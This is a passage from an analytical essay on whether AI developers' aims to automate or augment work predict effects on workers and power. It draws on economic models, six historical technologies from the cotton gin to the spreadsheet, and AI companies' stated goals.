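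The essay also describes Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was already almost 95% accurate when Acemoglu began using it in 1997 after an injury to his arms. The inventors' aims had little influence after Dragon was sold in 2000. The buyer soon went bankrupt, and a later owner shifted its focus from consumers to hospitals and businesses. By Acemoglu's account, speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better today than in 2000, despite great progress in the underlying technology.

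It is hard to establish how much automation is too much. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that they have no authoritative estimates of how investment is split between automation and pro-worker tools, and that they rely on anecdotes. They also concede that pro-worker AI may simply be less profitable. They word the abstract more cautiously in the NBER version than in the Brookings version, writing only that the market failures "may lead to underinvestment".

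Acemoglu and colleagues' best example of intent at work compares two apps. Empowerment Companion, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs disabled people, advises cleaners on stains and checks their finished work by camera. Amazon uses the other app, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is not very different, and write that "the difference between these tools is intention". But they can't say whether employers will eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they use it the way Amazon uses Flex. If employers do use it that way, the app's designers will have supplied a monitoring system without meaning to.

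The blogger and economist Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, doubts that technologists can steer AI's effects on workers at all. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would disappear within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed instead. Smith asks how people who misjudged that could deliberately invent AI that complements workers. Intent can still shape design, since a developer can decide whether a system acts alone or waits for approval, but such misjudgments make intent a worse predictor of what happens to workers.

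### Steering technology or sharing the proceeds

A society could also let developers build whatever makes the most money and then redistribute the income. Korinek and Stiglitz find that a government should choose the technology that produces the most and share the output afterwards, provided it can move money between people without waste. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also finds that taxes and transfers could leave every group of workers better off from AI, assuming people work the same amount however much their wages are taxed.

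Steering becomes worthwhile when redistribution is wasteful or impossible. A model in the 2025 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper can show the trade-off. In an economy with 100 tasks, 40 units of machinery and 60 units of labour, where every unit is equally good at any task, output is highest when machines do 40 tasks. If that output is 100, workers receive 60 and the machines' owners 40. If the government limits machines to 35 tasks, output falls by only 0.5%, but workers' income rises to 64.7 and the owners' falls to 34.8. The owners lose 5.2 and workers gain 4.7, so about a tenth of what the owners lose doesn't reach workers. Steering is therefore the better method if taxes and benefits would waste more than a tenth of the money they take from owners.

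If the government goes further and limits machines to 30 tasks, the loss rises to about 29% of what the owners give up in this second step. A well-run welfare system could probably lose less, so in this model the case for steering is strongest for small changes.

The steering also has to be in the right direction. Korinek and Stiglitz say that an invention helps workers more if it complements their labour, if the workers it affects are poor, and if labour receives a large part of the spending on the product. They consider it more realistic that labour and capital are poor substitutes. A well-meaning developer could easily miss their conclusion that raising wages then calls for inventions that make capital more productive, much as the bakery's staff needed more ovens.

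In the newest version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but shrink beyond a critical threshold, after which governments should rely more on redistribution. For example, if a person's work is worth £1 an hour, doubling its value still doesn't give them enough to live on.

These comparisons are about income and wellbeing. In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek assumes that jobs are worth preserving because they give people meaning or because paying people in other ways is too difficult politically. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power adds another reason, since a benefit payment can replace people's wages but not their influence. Steering might therefore be worth more than Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold implies, although it would still have to keep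 people actually useful.

### The argument that nobody can steer

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that a developer's intent to automate or augment work doesn't matter in the long run. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they call the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them "a false choice". They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where people can put barriers in its way but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

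Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever the inventors are. Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power to train a system like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

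Luke Drago accepts in *Technocalvinism* that many people will notice the same opportunity once a new technology creates it. But he points out that not all opportunities are taken in a fixed order, since people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. He also argues that modern AI arrived early because people made unprofitable choices, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the donations that started OpenAI. Simultaneous invention meant that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but Bell got the patent and Gray did not, which is a large difference when the question is who holds power.

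Barnett and colleagues also cite the convergence of isolated societies as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, a monarch and a standing army. Drago replies that the Aztecs used wheels on toys but never for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, which Drago doubts, since people can push carts and the Incas had llamas. The animals may matter more than he allows. Even so, broad similarities are weak evidence for Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Two societies can both have AI and still differ greatly in what it does and who controls it.

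Barnett and colleagues then consider bans. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They discount the ban on human cloning because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

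Drago notes that the determinists' claim has narrowed from technology in general to technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage. He calls it unfalsifiable, because any technology that people successfully refuse can be dismissed as not important enough. His counterexample is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was uncompetitive, until experience made it cheap. That is a better model for pro-worker AI than a ban, since it relies on building an alternative. Nuclear weapons are also weaker evidence for determinism than the determinists suggest. States built them, but stockpiles are much smaller than at the height of the Cold War, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

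The economic part of the case is much harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues compare a vacuum cleaner, which helps a person clean faster but still needs that person, with a robot that cleans alone. A manufacturer could build a thousand such robots to clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to be true of almost every job, and they expect any country that declines full automation to fall far behind.

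Drago, whose own company builds AI for individuals, replies that workers whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and that having many such customers would give developers more feedback and help them improve the tools faster. He adds that frontier AI research depends on a few highly sought-after people, who can choose where to work. Both points are reasonable for now. But Drago concedes that the market for such tools depends on people having money to spend, and could collapse once enough of them have lost their jobs. The researchers' leverage would also shrink if AI took over more of the research. His replies therefore support acting early, but don't show that augmentation would outcompete automation in the long run.

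Whether a developer's intent can survive competition depends heavily on how soon full automation could arrive. In his essay, Acemoglu recalls estimating two years earlier that AI would take over no more than 5% of work in ten years. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), published the same month, reports that he called 10% job displacement within a decade likely. If even a prominent sceptic is raising his estimates, a plan that depends on AI needing human help for a long time looks riskier than it did.

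Even if full automation is inevitable, its timing, design and ownership may not be. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, compares automation to the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but that Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that people can choose whether to hasten automation, so they accept that its timing is open. A twenty-year delay could give voters time to change who owns the machines.

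The determinist case also treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Its examples come mostly from rival states and firms that couldn't trust one another to hold back. If governments or companies get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them, these past failures become a weaker guide to the future. Belief in inevitability can make coordination harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who think transformative AI is certain feel pressure to build it first, which makes a race more likely.

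### A worked example of selection

Competition can also change an industry's aims even if no company changes its own. Suppose companies that want to augment workers start with 80% of the AI market and their sales grow by 20% a year, while companies that want to automate work start with 20% and their sales grow by 60% a year. The augmenting companies' share falls to about 49% after five years and 18% after ten.

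None of these companies has failed. The augmenting group's sales are more than six times what they were at the start. If surveyed, its founders would be as sincere as ever about augmenting work, but customers would be buying most of their AI from companies that aim to automate it.

| What happens to growth | Augmenting share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Automating companies grow 60% a year | 49% | 18% |
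| As above, and a tenth of the augmenting group's business switches sides each year | 24% | 4% |
| A tax or liability rule cuts the automating companies' growth to 40% | 65% | 46% |
| Both groups grow 20% from the start | 80% | 80% |
| Both groups grow 20%, but only from year 5 | 49% | 49% |

The growth rates are invented, and real ones would change from year to year. The example shows that a small, early change in the growth gap can matter more than strong convictions. Closing the gap after five years only stops the decline. Winning back the lost share in the next five years would take an equally large gap in the other direction.

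Liability can close the price gap between automating work and augmenting it. An insurer might be able to process a claim automatically for £1, or pay £3 for a clerk with an AI assistant. If one in 100 automated claims goes wrong in a way the clerk would have caught, and the law makes the insurer pay £200 each time, the automated claim costs £3 on average too. Customers can also close the gap by paying extra for human service. In MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, Acemoglu calls marketing agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". If he is right, augmenting companies would grow faster, and competition would favour them whether or not their founders cared about workers.

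### What would let intent matter

A developer's intent can have an effect of its own only if the developer is able to choose something other than the most profitable product. Policy can make that possible. Acemoglu's essay recommends equal taxes on labour and capital, and subsidies for demonstration projects, either of which would make it cheaper to act on a preference for augmentation. If the policy is strong enough, though, companies will build pro-worker tools whatever they intend, and the law will be a better guide for forecasters than mission statements. Policy can also concentrate power. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction, and Gans worries that confining AI to approved uses would leave experimentation to a few.

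Slow imitation also helps a developer keep to its intent. If rivals need five years to copy a good assistant for nurses, its developer can earn enough in that time that it doesn't have to turn the assistant into a replacement for nurses, but if they need only five months, one of them will probably offer the replacement. Control of standards can last longer than a lead over imitators. If hospitals already exchange records through a company's system, the company could require any AI connected to it to get a nurse's approval before changing a treatment.

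Developers with market power have the most freedom to act on their intent. Giving up ten points of profit margin for a principle would leave a company with a 40% margin profitable but put one with a 5% margin at a loss. But the same freedom protects a company that is determined to automate, and Acemoglu lists concentrated markets among the reasons that pro-worker rivals struggle. A developer's intent should therefore predict its products best where a few companies already have a lot of power, partly because customers and rivals there can do little to overrule it.

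## Historical cases of technologies built to replace or assist workers

Inventors have tried to replace or assist workers for centuries, so history offers some evidence of how well their aims predicted the results. For each of six well-known cases, from the cotton gin to the spreadsheet, this section describes what the makers said they wanted, how people used the technology, what happened to demand for the workers, and who gained control.

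### The cotton gin

The cotton that grows across most of the American South has sticky seeds, and a person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. In 1793, while staying on a plantation in Georgia, Eli Whitney built a machine that pulled the fibres through gaps too narrow for the seeds. He expected to get rich from it, and he told his father in a letter that one man and a horse could now do more than fifty men with the old machines, "without throwing any class of People out of business".

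Whitney was right that the gin would not reduce the demand for labour, with terrible consequences. The machine automated cleaning but not planting or picking, which became the bottleneck. British mills would buy almost any amount of cotton, so planters bought more enslaved people to grow it. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Slave traders and migrating planters forced roughly a million enslaved people to move from the older states to the cotton lands further south and west.

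The gin made this kind of cotton worth growing on such a scale, but it wasn't the only cause. The enslaved population would have grown without it, Britain was mechanising its textile industry, and the US government was taking land from Native Americans and opening it to planters.

In the task model, this is the productivity effect at its strongest, since automating one task raised demand for people in the others. Enslaved people could not use that demand to ask for higher pay, as free workers could have, so when the value of their labour rose, the money went to whoever owned or sold them. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of the enslaved population also counted toward seats in Congress, so its growth gave white Southerners more votes there. This is a serious exception to the fourth link, because demand for labour gives people power only if they are free to withhold their work.

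Whitney himself gained little control. He and his partner wanted two-fifths of the cotton they cleaned as payment, but planters built copies of his cotton gin instead.

### The automatic telephone exchange

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic telephone exchange in 1889. At the time, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The story goes that the local operator was sending Strowger's customers to her husband, a rival undertaker, so Strowger set out to get rid of operators. If the story is true, it is the clearest example of intent to automate among these cases. Both Agrawal and colleagues and Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, use the word "allegedly" when they tell it.

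Strowger's motive had little influence on how the technology spread. The first buyers were small independent telephone companies, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T, which dominated the industry, tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no better than its operators. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

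AT&T changed its mind about automatic switching because its network was growing. A network of 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, and operators in big cities had to pass calls to one another. The company feared that it would eventually need most of the young women in American cities as operators. It couldn't simply replace operators with machines, because operators also timed calls, wrote bills and helped confused callers. It also had to put letters on the dial, since callers were used to asking for an exchange by name.

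The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, although almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. It fell to 153,000 by 1940. These national totals don't show what happened in each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measures the local effects by comparing similar places that switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, waited until 1939. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 dropped by 50% to 80% after the switch. These losses amounted to nearly 2% of all the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired.

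Because women often changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to track individual operators. They compared each operator with similar working women in her neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the rate otherwise expected. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The operators who kept working were more likely to be in worse-paid occupations.

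Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because offices hired more secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had fallen to make this possible. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before.

The case that the dial concentrated power is much weaker. AT&T was already a regulated monopoly after a 1913 settlement with the government, and it reached 79% of US telephones by the early 1930s largely by buying its competitors. If anything, Strowger's switches first helped those competitors. Operators did lose leverage, because a strike like the one that shut down telephone service across most of New England in April 1919 is difficult when callers can dial for themselves. But company-run unions had replaced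 the operators' independent unions by the early 1920s, before most cities got dials. Cities where operators had unionised were 8.6 percentage points more likely to switch to dial by 1940, but city size explained far more.

### Two ways to automate a machine shop

Machine tools such as lathes cut metal into parts, and until the 1940s a skilled machinist guided the cutting by hand. Engineers then found two ways to automate the work. With record-playback, which General Electric and other firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and the tape was then played back to make copies. With numerical control, programmers worked out the cutter's path from the blueprint and turned it into code, so the instructions no longer came from the shop floor. John Parsons, who made helicopter blades, sold this idea to the US Air Force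 in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

Manufacturers adopted numerical control, and record-playback almost disappeared. Noble (1979) argues in *Social choice in machine design* that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. GE's engineers began their automation project soon after machinists led the largest strike in the company's history. When GE demonstrated record-playback to potential customers, one asked for a system that would "do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control freed management from depending on the operator.

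Noble's history is the best evidence in these six cases that what powerful people want can affect which machine gets built. It is weaker evidence that a developer's intent does. Lowell Holmes, who ran the GE project, was inspired by a magazine article called "Machines Without Men". By Noble's account, he was also trying to replace machinists, but his system still needed one to make every tape. The same aim led to two designs with very different effects on who controlled the work, and customers chose between them.

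Numerical control also won for good economic reasons, several of which Noble concedes. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make. Numerical control also promised to save more on the templates and clamps that guided older machines. Above all, the Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. EBSCO's *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools* adds that skilled machinists were scarce after the war. Noble replies that firms rarely checked whether the machines had paid for themselves, so they took the financial case partly on faith. That is a fair point about the managers' motives, but it doesn't show that record-playback would have won if managers had trusted their machinists.

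The machines' effect on machinists depended on where they worked. In large plants, managers usually gave the programming to office staff. When Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators couldn't write the simple programs, the managers gave technical reasons, then admitted that they didn't want operators to do it. But in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, a toolmaker named B. Kuttner wrote that he had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He thought the machinist's work became more like an architect's. Kuttner also claimed that small shops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them. Kuttner's own shops probably worked as he described but weren't typical.

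The effect on employment came later, after the design had changed. The machines built to meet the Air Force's demand for great precision were too expensive for most firms. Japanese makers, with government support, left out the costly sensors and sold a cheaper machine that was good enough for ordinary parts. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) compared American industries that used types of tool that were computerised early with industries that used other types. By 1990, computerised tools had spread about 10 percentage points further in aircraft making than in car making. A gap of that size was associated with about 11% fewer production workers, 19% more college graduates and a labour share 1.6 points lower.

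Other work made up for most of these losses. In the areas most exposed to the new tools, men moved into other kinds of manufacturing and into shops and wholesalers, and women's employment rose. Boustan and colleagues also found that the job losses fell mainly on workers outside unions, even though managers had chosen the technology partly to weaken organised workers. Firms with unions either bought the machines more slowly or cut their workforce more gradually.

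Control became more concentrated at first, both within large plants and among firms. The Air Force pushed the industry to adopt a programming language that required a large computer and skilled mathematicians, which shut many small firms out of military contracts. Cheaper machines later reversed some of this, and by 1983 the smallest shops were increasing their share of the equipment.

### Engelbart, McCarthy and the personal computer

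In the 1960s, John McCarthy and Douglas Engelbart ran laboratories near Stanford University with opposite aims for computers. McCarthy had helped coin the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop on making machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Engelbart wanted computers to help people solve problems too complex for them to handle alone, and set out his plan in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, clickable links between documents, and two people editing the same text from different places.

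Engelbart's ideas went into the personal computer. Some of his engineers moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Apple and Microsoft later built on Xerox's work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) trace their proposals for AI that collaborates with people to the same tradition in computer science. Engelbart had imagined trained teams using computers to work on humanity's hardest problems, but most offices bought them to write letters and keep accounts.

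Word processors made each typist faster, as an augmenting tool should, but they also let managers correct their own drafts, so managers no longer needed anyone to type them. The US government's household survey counted about 900,000 typists in 1983 and fewer than 100,000 by the early 2020s. Other people benefited from software. Agrawal and colleagues cite research that matched firms' software spending with their employees' pay and found that the spending raised the earnings of high-wage workers more than those of low-wage workers.

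McCarthy's programme tried to imitate people, but it replaced very few workers for decades because its systems couldn't do most jobs. One of its most useful early results was time-sharing, which McCarthy championed. Time-sharing made computers a better tool for people by letting many of them use one machine at once, which made it practical for each to work with it directly.

Personal computers both spread and concentrated power. People who used to depend on a company's computer department could now do their own analysis or publish their own newsletter. But in 1999 a US court found that Microsoft had monopoly power over the operating systems that most of these machines ran on, an outcome neither Engelbart nor McCarthy had planned.

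### Cash machines and mobile banking

Barclays installed what is usually considered the first cash machine at a north London branch in 1967, and the first in the United States followed two years later. The makers had mixed aims. John Shepherd-Barron, who led the work on the Barclays machine, later said he had the idea after arriving at his bank too late to get money, which suggests he wanted to improve service. But banks also wanted to spend less on staff to count out notes, and the American name, automated teller machine, describes a replacement for the teller.

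Automated teller machines took over much of bank tellers' work. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. On those figures, the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%, instead of the 35% it would have fallen without new branches. Nationwide, the number of tellers grew from roughly half a million in the early 1980s to about 560,000 in 2010.

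Cash machines were only part of the reason banks opened new branches. In the same period, state governments and Congress were relaxing laws that had limited where banks could open them. Tellers may have kept their jobs partly because of these legal changes.

Teller employment later fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 364,000 tellers in 2022, 35% fewer than in 2010. Tadepalli blames the iPhone, which let people bank without visiting a branch. Mergers and the 2008 financial crisis also closed branches, so the phone probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, the iPhone, which wasn't designed with tellers in mind, may have harmed them more than the ATM, which was built to do a teller's task but left tellers in work for forty years.

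The number of US commercial banks fell from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 4,000 in the early 2020s, so the market became more concentrated. But changes in the law made it easier for banks to merge, and those changes are enough to explain the concentration without the cash machine.

### The spreadsheet

Dan Bricklin had the idea for the electronic spreadsheet as a student at Harvard Business School, where changing one number in a business plan meant recalculating all the others by hand. He and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc in 1979. They wanted to spare people like Bricklin this tedious task, so their intent was fairly clearly to augment work.

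Managers and accountants used the spreadsheet to answer questions that had been too laborious before, such as what would happen to profits if interest rates rose by two points. A household survey counted about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in the United States in 1983 and about 1.6 million in 2000. Over the same period, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from almost 2 million to about 1.7 million. The spreadsheet seems to have helped managers and accountants, who decided what to calculate, and hurt the clerks who did the calculations.

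It probably wasn't the main cause of either change. Total US employment grew by about a third in those years, so the number of accountants grew only somewhat faster than employment overall. Payroll and accounting software also took over clerks' work.

The spreadsheet's inventors didn't patent it. Lotus overtook them with a rival program within a few years, and Microsoft's Excel later overtook Lotus. Finance departments may have gained influence within their companies because they could produce a forecast for any proposal, but there is no good measure of this.

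### How often intent matched the result

An intent to replace workers matches the outcome when demand for those workers fell and when control became more concentrated. An intent to assist workers matches when demand held up or rose and when control did not become more concentrated. Whitney's gin counts as assistance here because he promised that nobody would lose work.

| Technology | Makers' aim | Main use | Demand for the workers | Who gained control | Labour match? | Power match? |
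|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | Save labour without costing jobs | Expanding cotton plantations | Rose greatly | Enslavers | Yes | No |
| Automatic exchange | Remove operators (allegedly) | Running large networks | Fell after each city switched | AT&T, but mostly for other reasons | Yes | Unclear |
| Numerical control | Make parts without relying on machinists | Aircraft parts, later general metalwork | Fell for production workers | Managers and large firms, at first | Yes | Yes |
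| Personal computer | Help people think (Engelbart) | Office work | Fell for typists, rose for many graduates | Individual users and Microsoft | No | Unclear |
| Cash machine | Give out cash without tellers | Longer hours and cheaper branches | Rose slightly until 2010 | Large banks, mostly for other reasons | No | Unclear |
| Spreadsheet | Spare people recalculation | Forecasts and budgets | Rose for accountants, fell for clerks | Possibly finance departments | Yes | Unclear |

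Intent matched the effect on labour in four of the six cases. It matched the effect on power in one case but not in another, and the remaining four can't be scored.

Four matches out of six is weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce four or more 34% of the time. The score also depends on judgement calls. It would fall to two if we counted bookkeepers instead of accountants and used the national number of telephone operators in 1930, which was still rising. It would rise to six if we counted graduates instead of typists and judged the cash machine by the number of tellers in 2022, although that last match would be a coincidence, since mobile phones had a lot to do with that number. The power column is even weaker evidence, because governments and mergers were changing the same industries at the same time.

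The choice of cases introduces a bias too. People remember the cash machine because tellers kept their jobs, contrary to expectations, while machines that replaced the workers they were meant to replace get less attention. A list of famous cases therefore probably includes too many surprises, which would make intent look like a worse predictor than it is. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying large numbers of patents or robots.

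Intent is also difficult to establish after the fact. Whitney's letter and Engelbart's report were written at the time, but the Strowger story may be a legend. Shepherd-Barron and Noble's engineers were recalling events from years before and already knew how things had turned out, so even if they were sincere, they might have remembered the motive that made the better story.

### *Power and Progress* and its critics

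*Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, makes the strongest case that people can choose what technology does to workers. They use a thousand years of history to argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the idea that better technology eventually raises everyone's pay. Their examples include the cotton gin and medieval Europe, where they argue that landlords and the Church took most of the gains from better mills and ploughs.

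Acemoglu and Johnson say that workers share in the gains from a technology only if it raises their marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. A factory that replaces 90 of its 100 workers with robots may have ten times the output per worker, but an eleventh worker might add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract staff. Workers also need enough power to claim a share, through unions, elections or laws.

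Acemoglu and Johnson use these conditions to explain the Industrial Revolution. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then began to catch up, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to railways and other industries that created new work, and to unions and voting reforms that gave workers more influence.

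Allen explains the same figures differently. In his account, the new machinery made capital scarce and profits high, and wages rose once factory owners had reinvested enough of those profits. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have chosen technology that was better for workers. Both explanations fit the timing, and it is hard to distinguish between them using one country's history.

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) reports that employment in American textiles, steel and cars grew for decades while machines made each worker more productive, and then began to fall. He attributes the change to the elasticity of demand, which was high at first and later fell. If he is right, the same kind of machine can add jobs in one period and remove them in a later one.

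Acemoglu and Johnson also know how each case turned out, which developers can't know when they are building a technology. Smith doubts whether anyone can tell in advance which inventions will complement workers, and that doubt applies to most of these cases. Engelbart, for example, had no obvious reason to worry about how his work would affect typists.

The history of machine tools supports Acemoglu and Johnson on one important point, because the Air Force and Japan's government got very different machines by asking for different things. Factories everywhere ended up with computerised tools anyway, as a determinist such as Barnett could point out, but the path affected which firms could afford them and when, and both bear on who holds power.

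*Power and Progress* gives the developer's intent a limited role. Acemoglu and Johnson think the visions of powerful people matter. Their example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman behind the Suez Canal, who persuaded investors to back a sea-level canal in Panama. The project collapsed in 1889 after about 20,000 workers had died. But in their account, a vision prevails when its owner can persuade or overrule everyone else, and workers do well when somebody is strong enough to push back. A forecaster who accepted this argument would look at unions, voting rights and who was paying for the research before considering the inventor's intent.

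The book's hopeful examples and the other cases here all come from periods when employers still needed most people for something, since none of these technologies could do more than a small part of human work. Young women who could no longer become operators became secretaries, and machinists' sons could go to college. An AI system that could also do the secretary's job and the graduate's would close off those routes. The closest parallel in the six cases is the Depression, when there was little other work to move into. Feigenbaum and Gross found that where demand was that weak, new jobs for young women did not seem to make up for those lost to the dial.

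## What AI developers say they want and what they build

AI developers have left a much fuller record of their aims than Whitney or Strowger did, in charters, manifestos and product pages. The first link can therefore be tested by comparing these companies' stated aims with the products they sell.

### Stated aims

Since its 2018 charter, OpenAI has defined AGI in terms of outperforming people at work. On 1 May 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Tadepalli that the company wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Five weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". But the first of the three goals they list is an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its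 staff, by March 2028.

Those positions are compatible if people choose the research questions and AI does most of the rest. Altman and Pachocki say that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". But a few people could make those decisions for an enormous amount of research, so their plan doesn't imply that OpenAI or anyone else would need many researchers.

Meta has drawn the sharpest contrast with its rivals. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". In his letter *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he promised "invention, not automation" and predicted that employment would grow. He also wrote that companies may shrink but there will be more of them (quoted in AdNews, *Zuckerberg's AI manifesto*, 2026).

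Anthropic's best-known statements about jobs are forecasts. *Don't go quietly into the AI night* (Cohen, 2026) lists several, including a warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A person can predict job losses without wanting them. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, Noah Smith thinks Anthropic sees itself as giving society time to prepare, although many people hear its warnings as a threat. But Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also describes the kind of AI he expects to build, which can take on tasks that last for weeks and complete them autonomously, as a capable employee would.

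Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used to summarise its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. That goal leaves open what happens to workers. In 2025 he said Google wanted to build a universal assistant that could plan and act on a person's behalf.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control ahead of finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. Cohen also lists a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that most professional work done on computers would be fully automated within 18 months. The draft and the prediction are compatible because keeping control of AI is a different aim from keeping people employed, and a system that always obeys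 its owner can still do an accountant's job.

The two smallest companies state their aims most clearly. Mechanize wants to automate all work, and Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting engineers to help. Gavriel Cohen runs NanoCo, a start-up that makes software for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs. He wants a future with "humans at the center with AI as an amplifier".

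| Developer | Stated aim | What it sells and how it charges | What it promotes or is working towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools that "augment and elevate people" | ChatGPT and agents by subscription; models by usage | Coding, computer use and professional work; an automated AI researcher |
| Anthropic | A safe transition to powerful AI | Claude and a coding agent, by subscription or usage | Coding and computer use; AI that works alone for weeks |
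| Google DeepMind | Solve intelligence, then other problems | Gemini and a coding agent, by subscription or usage | Mathematics, science and coding; a universal assistant |
| Meta | "Invention, not automation" | A free agent, with a planned cut of transactions; advertising | Personal superintelligence |
| Microsoft | Human control first (draft) | Copilot and agents, by licence or usage | Models that fail a task rather than break rules |
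| Mechanize | Automate all work | Training environments, sold to AI developers | Agents that do whole jobs |
| NanoCo | AI as an "amplifier" | Software infrastructure for companies' agents | Agents that people direct |

All seven companies sell agents or help others to build them, so the entries in the second column don't predict whether a company is helping to build AI that can finish tasks alone. Mechanize and NanoCo, for example, both think agents are worth building, though they disagree about almost everything else.

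Developers also advertise similar tests. They have promoted their models with SWE-bench, which checks whether a system can fix real faults in software, and OpenAI created GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's. Both score what the AI produces by itself, so a developer could do very well on them without making anyone better at their job.

Seven companies are a small sample, and most of them make general-purpose models. Intent may well predict the design of specialised products better, as with the app that advises cleaners on stains. The companies also turned to agents at about the same time, when models became good enough to work unaided for long periods. Before that, a company that wanted to replace workers could often sell only an assistant.

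### Dots and Muse

OpenAI and Meta released similar agents within three weeks of each other, which makes them useful to compare. Meta's agent, Muse, came first, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as proactively helping people meet their goals. Meta says Muse helps a person make a plan and then "advances the work on its own" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user.

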